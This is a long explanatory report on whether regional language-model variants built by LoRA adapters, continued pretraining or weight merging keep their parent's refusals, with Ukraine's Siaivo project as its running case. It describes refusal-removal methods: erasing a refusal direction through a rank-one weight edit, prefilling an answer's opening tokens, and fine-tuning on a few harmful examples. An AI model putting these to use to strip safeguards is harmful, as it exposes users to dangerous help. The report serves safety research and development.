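# Do regional adapters and merged variants keep the safety behaviour of the model they are built on?

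## What a regional variant is and how one is built

A regional variant is a language model adapted to the language, law or norms of one country or region. Because training a large model from scratch is so expensive, developers usually adapt an existing one by altering its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The safety-trained model they start from is the variant's parent model, and all the variants of one parent form a variant family. A safety-trained parent declines requests for help with building a bomb or poisoning someone. Developers usually want the variant to decline them too, but several adaptation methods can unintentionally weaken this behaviour. Most evidence on this comes from open-weight models (models that anyone can download and change) with up to about 14 billion weights.

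Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and the mobile operator Kyivstar are building a national model of this kind, named Siaivo, by adapting Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, Kyivstar is paying for and leading the work and will then hand the model to the state. The ministry plans to finish a test version by the end of December 2026 and open it to the public in January 2027. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that the state wants to use the model for a government assistant called Diia AI, an assistant for schools, and tools for analysing legislation. The project is partly motivated by control, and *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) reports that Ukraine will favour AI systems it can run on its own servers. A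 ministry that does so also gives up any filters a provider runs around a hosted model, so more depends on the behaviour trained into the weights.

The ministry wants the model to write correct Ukrainian, and the team is reworking the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads, to process Ukrainian faster and more accurately. Ukrainian law may also forbid an answer that the parent model gives freely, or permit advice that the parent avoids. The model also needs local norms and knowledge, such as how to address an official, which office issues a document, or how to talk about the war.

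Other behaviour should stay the same as the parent's. The assistant should refuse to help with a nerve agent in Ukrainian just as the parent does in English, and it should be no more likely to invent a statute or slant an account of events. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) takes much the same approach to the company's own models, allowing language, law and norms to vary. The tests that InternetUA describes for Siaivo cover only some of this. A committee of more than 70 specialists judges the model on linguistic, cultural-historical, ethical-legal and technical grounds, and the safety criteria are resistance to hallucination (invented facts), disinformation and bias, and the absence of discriminatory answers. These criteria do not include refusing dangerous requests, though the benchmarks the team has been preparing may cover it. Leaving it out would matter because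 many national models do worse on safety than the leading ones, according to *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025).

### Where refusals come from

A language model acquires its habits in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights θ to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, training lowers

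L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A model with only this training is called a pretrained model, and it continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions. In instruction training, the model continues training on pairs of requests and good replies so that it acts as an assistant. Safety training adds requests the model should refuse, and demonstrates or rewards refusal. Developers often run these last two stages together.

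Refusals therefore depend mostly on what developers do after pretraining. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compared how often models refused politically sensitive prompts and found that model size had no effect. Mixtral 8x7B was among the models that refused least, probably because its developers had applied no explicit safety tuning. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 instruction-tuned open-weight models, similarly found that the tendency to refuse stays stable within a model family across sizes and generations. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety training, because model families also differ in many other ways.

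Many researchers reserve the phrase "base model" for a pretrained model, but others use it for whatever model they started from. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses "base" for models that had all been through instruction training. razomua.media's *Google's Gemma 3 to serve as the foundation for a Ukrainian LLM* calls Gemma 3 the "base model" of the Ukrainian project. Google publishes Gemma 3 in both a pretrained and an instruction-tuned release, so it is unclear from the phrase which one the team uses. Press reports also differ on the generation. InternetUA names Gemma 3, while Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*, published a day later, names Gemma 4.

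A variant built from a safety-trained parent can lose the parent's refusals, while one built from a pretrained model may have no refusals until its developer adds them. Hawkins and colleagues give an example of this loss in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model by Meta. The original model refused when asked in English for the most covert place in London to commit a murder. After training on 1,000 harmless prompts and replies in Chinese, it answered the same English question with a suggestion in all three training runs. Researchers use the term "benign fine-tuning" for training on harmless data with no intention of weakening safety.

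### Adding an adapter

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Early adapters were extra layers between the existing ones, which slowed the model down because the computer had to process them in sequence. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which is now the most common kind of adapter.

Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the data passing through a layer. LoRA leaves such a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The variant then uses

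W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is a small number such as 8 or 16, and the constant α scales the change to the weights. B starts at zero, so before training W′ equals W and the variant behaves exactly like the model it is built on.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix W at rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers. W holds 4096 × 4096, or about 16.8 million, which is 128 times as many. The product BA has the same shape as W, so training B and A can change every entry of W, but the overall change has rank 16 or less. The number of trained values does not determine how large the change is. Hawkins and colleagues set α/r to 8 in their main runs and to 2 in a check, and the same B and A move the weights four times as far at 8 as at 2.

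After training, a developer can compute W′ once and run the model at its old speed, then subtract the change later to recover the parent. The developer can instead keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another, which saves storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies. A company that serves many countries could keep one parent and one small file per country.

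### Continuing pretraining on local text

Continued pretraining resumes training on the next-token objective, using local text. It usually updates all the weights, giving θ′ = θ + Δθ, where Δθ has as many entries as the model has weights. Developers choose it when a model has to learn a lot of new language and knowledge.

The Ukrainian project uses this method. Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model* reports the ministry's announcement that the main task is to train an open model further on the country's own data. InternetUA reports that the team is collecting text from about 90 state bodies, research institutions, media organisations and universities, and that the state archive service alone has supplied more than 10 terabytes. INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, has already released MamayLM, another Ukrainian model built on Gemma 3, in versions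 with 4 billion and 12 billion weights.

Archives and newspapers contain few examples of a dangerous request followed by a refusal, and the training loss L(θ) has no term that penalises a model for ceasing to refuse. Developers normally follow continued pretraining with a new round of instruction training, as happened with an early Siaivo prototype. They choose whether to include safety examples in that round, so a variant that produces excellent Ukrainian may have had none in it.

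### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, usually without further training. The basic unit is the task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before some training:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_parent.

A developer can scale task vectors and add them to the parent:

θ = θ_parent + Σᵢ λᵢτᵢ.

A ministry might add a task vector for Ukrainian at full strength (λ = 1) and one for legal drafting at half strength (λ = 0.5). An adapter fits the same formula, because (α/r)BA is the task vector for the matrix it changes. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines a task vector as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the pretrained model's. If the fine-tuned model descends from a safety-trained parent, a task vector measured that way also includes the weight changes from the parent's instruction and safety training, and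 scaling the vector down scales those changes down too.

Several rules for combining models are common. Averaging sets every λ to 1/N, which gives the mean of N models. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, picks the sign with the greater total for each weight, and averages the changes that have that sign. DARE deletes a share p of the entries in each task vector at random and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected total the same. SLERP blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the blended weights from shrinking in overall size.

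Suppose three task vectors change one weight by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. Averaging them gives +0.1. If TIES has trimmed none of the three, it discards the −0.2 and averages the other two, which gives +0.25. It would discard the −0.2 even if that change came from a model with extra safety training, because the rule uses only the size and direction of each change.

All of these rules require models with the same architecture and, in practice, a shared starting point. Reordering the units inside a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so the same position in two independently trained models tends to hold unrelated functions, and an average of the two is useless. Fine-tuned copies of one model keep its order and stay close together, which limits how much averaging can raise the loss. Song and Zheng show that, under standard assumptions,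 the loss at the midpoint of two models exceeds their mean loss by at most (c/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' weights and c limits how sharply the loss curves. A small loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that the merged model will keep its refusals, because that loss barely measures them.

### Measuring refusal and honesty

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to help. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Honesty, which is harder to define, means making no groundless claims, admitting gaps in knowledge, and not misleading by omission.

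The usual measure of safety is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, so a lower rate is safer. Many papers call this the attack success rate. SORRY-Bench, the test that Hawkins and colleagues used, contains 440 harmful requests across 44 topics. A low compliance rate means little on its own, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. The 21-model audit found that some models produced little unsafe output but also refused many harmless requests.

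Some responses to harmful requests are neither refusals nor harmful answers. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) tested Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. Before any further training, it refused 71.1% of harmful English requests and gave unsafe or controversial answers to 6.9%, so at least 22% of its responses were neither. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave 100 harmful requests in English and Somali to four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. All four refused far less often in Somali, but for three of them, most of the Somali answers that were not refusals were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. A fall in refusals therefore does not by itself show a rise in usable harmful help, especially in languages a model handles poorly.

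Since a study may produce many thousands of answers, researchers score most of them with an automatic judge, a second model that labels each answer. Dahir's judge, a version of Claude, sorted answers into refused, complied and unclear; it declined to classify 34 of 800, which Dahir labelled by hand. Hawkins and colleagues machine-translated non-English answers into English and scored them with a judge trained for SORRY-Bench. Nikkumbh and colleagues used a guard, a model built to classify content as safe or unsafe, on the answers in their original language. A judge can fail on languages that were rare in its training data. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of ten African languages, notes that a standard refusal classifier had no specific training in them and could read only 512 tokens, so it may have missed the end of longer texts.

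Nikkumbh and colleagues checked how much such errors distort a comparison between a parent and its variant. After they trained Tiny Aya Global on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, the guard flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which model had written them. They found increases of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 percentage points, compared with 14.1 from the guard for the same run. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 points, so part of the increase measured by the guard may reflect a change in how the model words its answers.

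## Why a small adapter can weaken refusals

Training on 1,800 harmless examples weakened Tiny Aya Global's refusals in Korean, even though none of the examples showed the model complying with a dangerous request. This can happen because a signal along a few directions in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses, and that signal mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer. A small change to the weights can weaken the signal or change how the answer opens, and an answer that opens with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to help.

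### The first evidence from harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat (7 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training on 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers largely removed both models' refusals. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on ten examples was enough and cost less than $0.20. Ten hand-written examples with no toxic content also worked, by training the models to put obedience first.

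Qi and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary data such as Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of requests and answers. This weakened safety too, though less than the deliberate attacks did. They suggested that new training might overwrite old behaviour (catastrophic forgetting), or that training for helpfulness might conflict with the caution that safety training had added. Their main Llama-2 runs updated every weight in the model, so those runs don't show how small a change can weaken safety.

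### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a token, each layer adds its output, entry by entry, to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which often has several thousand entries. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a feature of the text, such as its language or sentiment, can correspond to a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction, where the answer is about to begin. They then subtracted one average from the other:

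r = mean(x for harmful instructions) − mean(x for harmless instructions).

This gave one candidate vector for each layer and token position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing other behaviour least. Writing r̂ for the chosen vector scaled to length one, they could erase the direction from the residual stream x or add it:

erase: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

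add: x′ = x + r.

Erasing the direction at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, while adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

A developer can also build the erasure into the weights. Each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

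W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW).

Here r̂ is a single column and r̂ᵀW a single row, so the change to W has rank one, the smallest rank an adapter can have. It is a LoRA update with B = −r̂, A = r̂ᵀW and α/r = 1. Arditi and colleagues tested the edit on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a publicly available safety test. The compliance rate of Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, it rose from zero to 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines. Without that prompt, the edited Llama model complied with 79.9% of the requests.

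The edit by Arditi and colleagues shows that a low-rank change can switch refusal off, but they designed it to do that, whereas harmless training is not meant to. Their edit also changes the matrices that turn tokens into numbers, which LoRA adapters usually leave alone.

Later researchers found that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of these findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, arranged in multidimensional cones. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled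 one another more than they resembled refusals caused by a missing ability or an unclear request. Steering a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper traced this to a core shared by all the categories, with extra features for each category that shape the style of the refusal.

Different kinds of refusal share a core, so one small change can still affect many of them, and the original explanation of fragility largely holds. Because refusals also have structure beyond that core, an adapter could plausibly weaken them on some topics more than on others. A test with few topics could miss that difference.

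### A worked example

The following example is a simplification, with one matrix and one refusal direction. Suppose that a model refuses when the score

s = u·(Wx)

is above 0. The vector x is the internal activity that a harmful request produces, W is a weight matrix, and u is the refusal direction. For this request s is 1.0, so the model refuses. A rank-one adapter changes the score to

s′ = u·(Wx) + (α/r)(u·B)(Ax).

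The number Ax measures how strongly the request activates the adapter. The number u·B measures how far the adapter's output points along the refusal direction, and a negative value means it points away from refusal. If Ax = 1 and u·B = −0.2, the new score is 1.0 − 0.2(α/r).

With the same trained adapter weights, the score falls to 0.6 at α/r = 2, where the model still refuses, and to −0.6 at α/r = 8, where it no longer does. The outcome changes at α/r = 5.

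Real models choose among tokens by probability, so the change is more gradual. If the chance of refusing were 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), it would fall from 73% to 65% at the lower setting and to 35% at the higher one. A user who repeated the request several times would often get an answer even from the unmodified model.

To remove the refusal, training has to push B consistently away from u, because size alone isn't enough. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen B of length one would typically have a u·B of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in either direction. Even at α/r = 8, it would move the score by only about 0.13. Ordinary instruction data could push B away from u, because nearly every example shows the model answering a request. A change that makes direct answers more likely lowers the training loss, even if it also makes refusals of harmful requests less likely. This would be one form of the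 tension between helpfulness and caution that Qi and colleagues suggested. Some repair methods project the adapter's update onto directions that preserve refusals.

A real adapter changes many matrices, and later layers can strengthen or cancel what earlier ones do. Training also adjusts B and A to the chosen scale, so a developer who trains at α/r = 2 may end up with larger values in both. The arithmetic applies most directly when a developer changes the strength of a finished adapter.

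### The first tokens of an answer

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so instructions for making a poison are much more likely to follow "Sure, here are the steps" than "I can't help with". Qi et al. studied this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), mainly with Gemma and Llama-2 models. They concluded that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which they called shallow alignment, and that protecting those tokens during fine-tuning would make refusals harder to break.

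*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. It compared the safety-trained model with the pretrained version, which has no safety training, using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. In answers to harmful requests, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on, so the safety-trained model was much closer to the pretrained one after the opening.

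An attacker can exploit this by writing the opening of the answer. When Bach and colleagues supplied the first four tokens, the attack succeeded 47.5% of the time. They then reduced, at every position in the answer, the probability of tokens that were more likely under the pretrained model than under the safety-trained one. The attack's success rate fell to 0.2%, while most scores on tests of general ability moved by no more than a point or two. This result supports the view that weak training at later positions causes the problem. Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal is stronger for early tokens because those tokens influence everything after them.

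A formula from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, helps explain why the opening matters so much to an adapter. Let S be the probability that a model gives a safe answer. For a small change in the model's token probabilities, the change in S is approximately

ΔS ≈ Σ P(prefix) · Σ P(safe ending | prefix, next token) · ΔP(next token | prefix).

The outer sum runs over every possible beginning of an answer, the inner sum runs over every possible next token, and the result is averaged over requests. A change therefore counts in proportion to how often the model reaches the point where it applies. If a model opens 95% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, making it more likely to continue after "Sure" can affect at most the other 5%, while making "Sure" a more likely opening affects every request. Everyday instruction data consists mostly of answers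 that start helping immediately, so it trains the opening of the response.

Safety training does not have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with DPO. The staged models also resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer. Such attacks don't test whether refusals survive further training, but the result suggests that the fragility of refusals depends partly on how the developer trained the parent model.

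### Differences between model families and adapter methods

The mechanism explains how a small adapter could weaken refusals, but not how often ordinary adapters do. Results were mixed in the largest comparison, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* by Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025). They trained variants of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on two popular sets of conversations. They dropped 10 variants that failed to run and 19 whose conversation had become extremely poor, which left 235. They also trained 96 variants on a coding dataset. To measure safety, they reused 330 requests in 11 hazard categories from Qi and colleagues and calculated the percentage of each model's answers that an automatic guard labelled safe.

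The study covered LoRA and three other methods that leave the model's own weights fixed. IA³ learns vectors that scale some of the signals inside each layer. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning don't change the layers, but learn artificial input that is added to each request. Taraghi and colleagues based their LoRA settings on the most common choices among almost 50,000 adapters on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. They set α to 16 and r to 4, so α/r was 4. In the worked example above, that ratio would leave a score of 0.2, just enough for a refusal.

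Across the 235 conversational variants, safety fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The change differed greatly between the four starting models.

| Model | Safety score before | Safety training its developer describes | Result in Taraghi and colleagues' conversational runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.94 | Two stages, with unsafe and borderline prompts | Stable across methods |
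| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.94 | Safety among the aims of its later training data | Modest gains on average; falls under P-Tuning |
| Gemma-7B | 92.12 | Safety considered when choosing data; no separate stage described | Steepest decline, with falls in all 11 categories |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 55.15 | None | Most variable; frequent gains with LoRA and IA³, large falls with P-Tuning |

Only Gemma's average decline was significant. Gemma and Llama started with almost the same score, so a high score before adaptation doesn't predict how well a model will keep it. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that the location of a model's safety neurons may matter. Earlier research had found Gemma's mainly in its first and last layers, whereas those of Mistral and an older Llama model were mostly in deeper layers. The comparison is slightly uneven because technical problems kept the researchers from using DPO on Gemma,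 so all its variants came from ordinary training on example answers, which gave more variable results in the other models.

Mistral had no safety training, so its results provide little evidence about whether adapters preserve such training. An adapter that raises Mistral's score adds caution that the parent lacked. A developer building on Mistral would have to add most of the refusals anyway.

LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve or slightly improve safety, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning more often reduced it. P-Tuning lowered average safety in all 11 categories and Prompt-Tuning in seven. The number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the choice of conversational dataset had little consistent effect. Varying the LoRA rank changed the size of the shifts but not the order of the methods.

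These LoRA results are more reassuring than those of Qi and colleagues, who, according to Taraghi and colleagues, had found that some small adapters could disrupt safety even more than full training. The data may account for part of the difference. Taraghi and colleagues used conversations generated by ChatGPT and answers rated by GPT-4, both filtered for quality. Such answers may resemble a cautious assistant's more closely than Dolly's human-written ones do. However, safety in their study fell significantly below the parent models' level after training on coding data, which contained no conversation, although a direct comparison with matched conversational variants found no significant difference.

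Results by category varied more than the overall score. Answers about child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy violations became significantly less safe, while answers about malware became safer. The parent models had scored 98.33 on child abuse and only 67.50 on malware, so the child abuse score had almost no room to rise. Each category also had only 30 requests, so one changed answer moves a model's category score by more than three points. These results are a good reason to check categories separately, but they don't establish that refusals about child abuse are inherently the most fragile.

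### Differences between identical runs

Two variants made with the same data and settings can also differ, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed matters. They trained LoRA adapters for two small models, one Llama and one Mistral, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They repeated each training setup with five seeds and saved a copy, or checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. With some extra runs, this produced 150 checkpoints, which they tested on SORRY-Bench.

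The results varied most for the small Llama model after four passes through Dolly, with some randomness in how it chose each token. Repeated training runs with the same recipe produced compliance rates between 0.73 and 0.82, a gap of about 40 of the test's 440 requests. A developer who trained one model with each of two recipes and found a five-point difference couldn't tell whether the recipes or chance caused it. Repeating the test on a single finished model also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before it.

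Fraser and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning raised compliance substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but it is doubtful that this shows a loss of safety training. Although the paper describes its starting models as instruction-tuned, its footnotes link to pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Meta's documentation for the first, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives separate results for pretrained and instruction-tuned models and describes safety training under "Llama 3.2 Instruct". NVIDIA lists Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as different models. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* describes the Instruct model as a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3.

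If the experiments used the checkpoints linked in the footnotes, the models had no safety training to lose. A pretrained model may fail to fulfil a harmful request only because it continues the text instead of answering. Training on Alpaca or Dolly teaches it to answer, so it complies more often. If the footnotes are wrong and the experiments used the Instruct versions, the Llama results would be evidence about lost refusals. The Mistral results would still be weak evidence, because Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* states that even the Instruct model has no moderation mechanisms.

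The same doubt applies to the study's most interesting experiment. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers. Compliance ended up far lower than after training on the original answers, and one pass through the self-written Dolly answers even reduced it below the starting level. Because the adapter, the compression of the weights and the rest of the procedure were the same, they concluded that new content causes most of the damage. That conclusion is reasonable for either kind of starting model, but in a pretrained model the new content may have taught the skill of answering questions without displacing any refusals. The finding about random seeds holds either way, because it concerns how much otherwise identical runs vary.

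*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, reports less alarming results for models it identifies as instruction-tuned. The researchers trained two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. Only the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average. Both 8-billion-weight models ended close to their original rates of harmful answers, and Qwen-3-4B, which had started with a high rate, improved. The tasks and the judge differed from those in the earlier study, so the contrast doesn't prove that pretrained checkpoints caused the rise in that study, but it fits that explanation.

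The follow-up also exposed a measurement problem. Training on multiple-choice questions led some Qwen models to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Qwen-3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to almost 49% after one such task, although much of the output was useless. Results also depended on the test. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than its parent on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. All these tests were in English, but Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance rose as much as fourfold in some combinations of training and test language.

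### Whether fine-tuning removes safety or displaces it

Subtracting a LoRA adapter recovers the parent model, so the adapter cannot literally "remove the safety alignment features of the model", as Fraser and colleagues write that fine-tuning is known to do. It is more useful to ask whether training has destroyed the adapted model's mechanism for refusing or left it in place with something else overriding it.

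Several findings suggest displacement. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can stop refusing and still recognise a harmful request. They observed this under jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that recognition also persists while a model is writing a harmful answer. Its experiments inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer. The model's internal state at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content, more clearly the longer the answer had run. Neither result by itself shows that recognition survives further training, because jailbreak prompts and inserted tokens leave the model's weights unchanged.

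Huang and colleagues taught models to give safe answers, reversed this with unsafe examples, and then taught safety again. Before the last stage, they selected models whose safety had fallen back to roughly its original level, so that they all looked equally unsafe. The models with more safety training in the first stage relearned it faster, which suggests that the reversal had not fully erased that training. Similarly, models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour and then unlearned it picked it up again after a few steps of bad training.

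Their work also suggests why some refusals give way more easily than others. In the simplest version of their theory, where training on a token affects only that token, the pull back towards earlier behaviour is

F = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bⱼ².

Here p is the probability of a safe answer, aᵢ is the probability of token i among safe answers, and bⱼ is the probability of token j among unsafe ones. A negative F pulls the model away from safety. Suppose p is 0.9 and unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings, so Σ bⱼ² is 0.1. If every refusal opens with the same token, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and F is −0.89. If refusals have four equally likely openings, Σ aᵢ² is 0.25 and F is −0.215, about a quarter as strong.

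Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with four sets of safety examples, ranging from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only a cleaned version of Alpaca. A parent that learned to refuse in one stock phrase may therefore be a poor starting point for regional variants. The safety experiments started from pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B models and updated all their weights, so they are only indirect evidence about small adapters on a commercial parent.

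Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results with LoRA also suggest that adapter training doesn't completely erase safety behaviour. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the training data and then improved during later passes, even though the data contained no new safety examples. The researchers don't know what causes the recovery, and incoherent answers complicate some of the measurements. A more direct test would measure the harmfulness and refusal signals inside one safety-trained model before and after training an adapter on harmless data.

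The existing evidence suggests that displacement explains at least part of the weakening. This makes no difference to someone using the variant, because the model still fails to refuse. It matters to a developer who wants to repair the model, because reactivating old behaviour should take less training than teaching it from scratch. However, Huang and colleagues found that a repaired model can pass the same tests as its parent and still need much less training to become unsafe again.

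## Adapting a model to a language or country

Much of the evidence on benign fine-tuning comes from training and testing in English. A regional variant learns from text in another language, which most of its users also write in, so English experiments may not show how its refusals change. Hawkins and colleagues examined this by training models on the same harmless content in nine languages.

### The same harmless data in nine languages

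Hawkins and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 English requests and answers modelled on the Dolly dataset. They checked by hand that none was about a dangerous or offensive subject, then had Gemini translate the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained LoRA adapters on each of the nine sets for six instruction-tuned models: Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion weights, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for both one and three passes through the data, which gave 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 variants. The six original models and 27 runs with a different setting brought the total to 357 models.

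The researchers gave the variants SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of their training data. They translated the requests with Google Translate because language models often refused to translate them, and native speakers read every translation and rewrote the inaccurate ones. When the answers were translated back into English, reviewers judged at least 91% of the sampled translations accurate for six of the languages, but only 74% for Irish and Tagalog.

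Gemma-3-4B is the clearest example of how much the test language matters. After one pass through the Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. When tested in English, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests after training on other languages, and its behaviour hardly changed after training on English data.

The smaller Gemma-3-1B became more compliant in both tests with every training language except Irish, and its compliance rate often doubled. Both Llama models complied more in English, whatever language they were trained on. Their results in the training language were mixed, and Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant only in English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant in both tests with every training language except Chinese.

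In two-thirds of cases, compliance in the training language rose by a larger factor than when the same model was trained and tested in English. This count depends on using ratios, which exaggerate increases from a low starting point, and models usually started with lower compliance rates outside English. Gemma-3-1B's rate rose from 16.6% to 42.0% in Hindi after Hindi training, a factor of 2.5, and from 30.2% to 65.5% in English after English training, a factor of 2.2. The English rate still rose by more percentage points and ended higher.

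### Adapter strength and general ability

The main experiments used α/r = 8, a strong setting that Hawkins and colleagues chose to explore the risks thoroughly. They repeated part of the work at α/r = 2 with the three smallest models to check whether the strong setting had caused the changes. The table shows compliance rates in percent.

| Model | Training language | English test: original | α/r = 2 | α/r = 8 | Training-language test: original | α/r = 2 | α/r = 8 |
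|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
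| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

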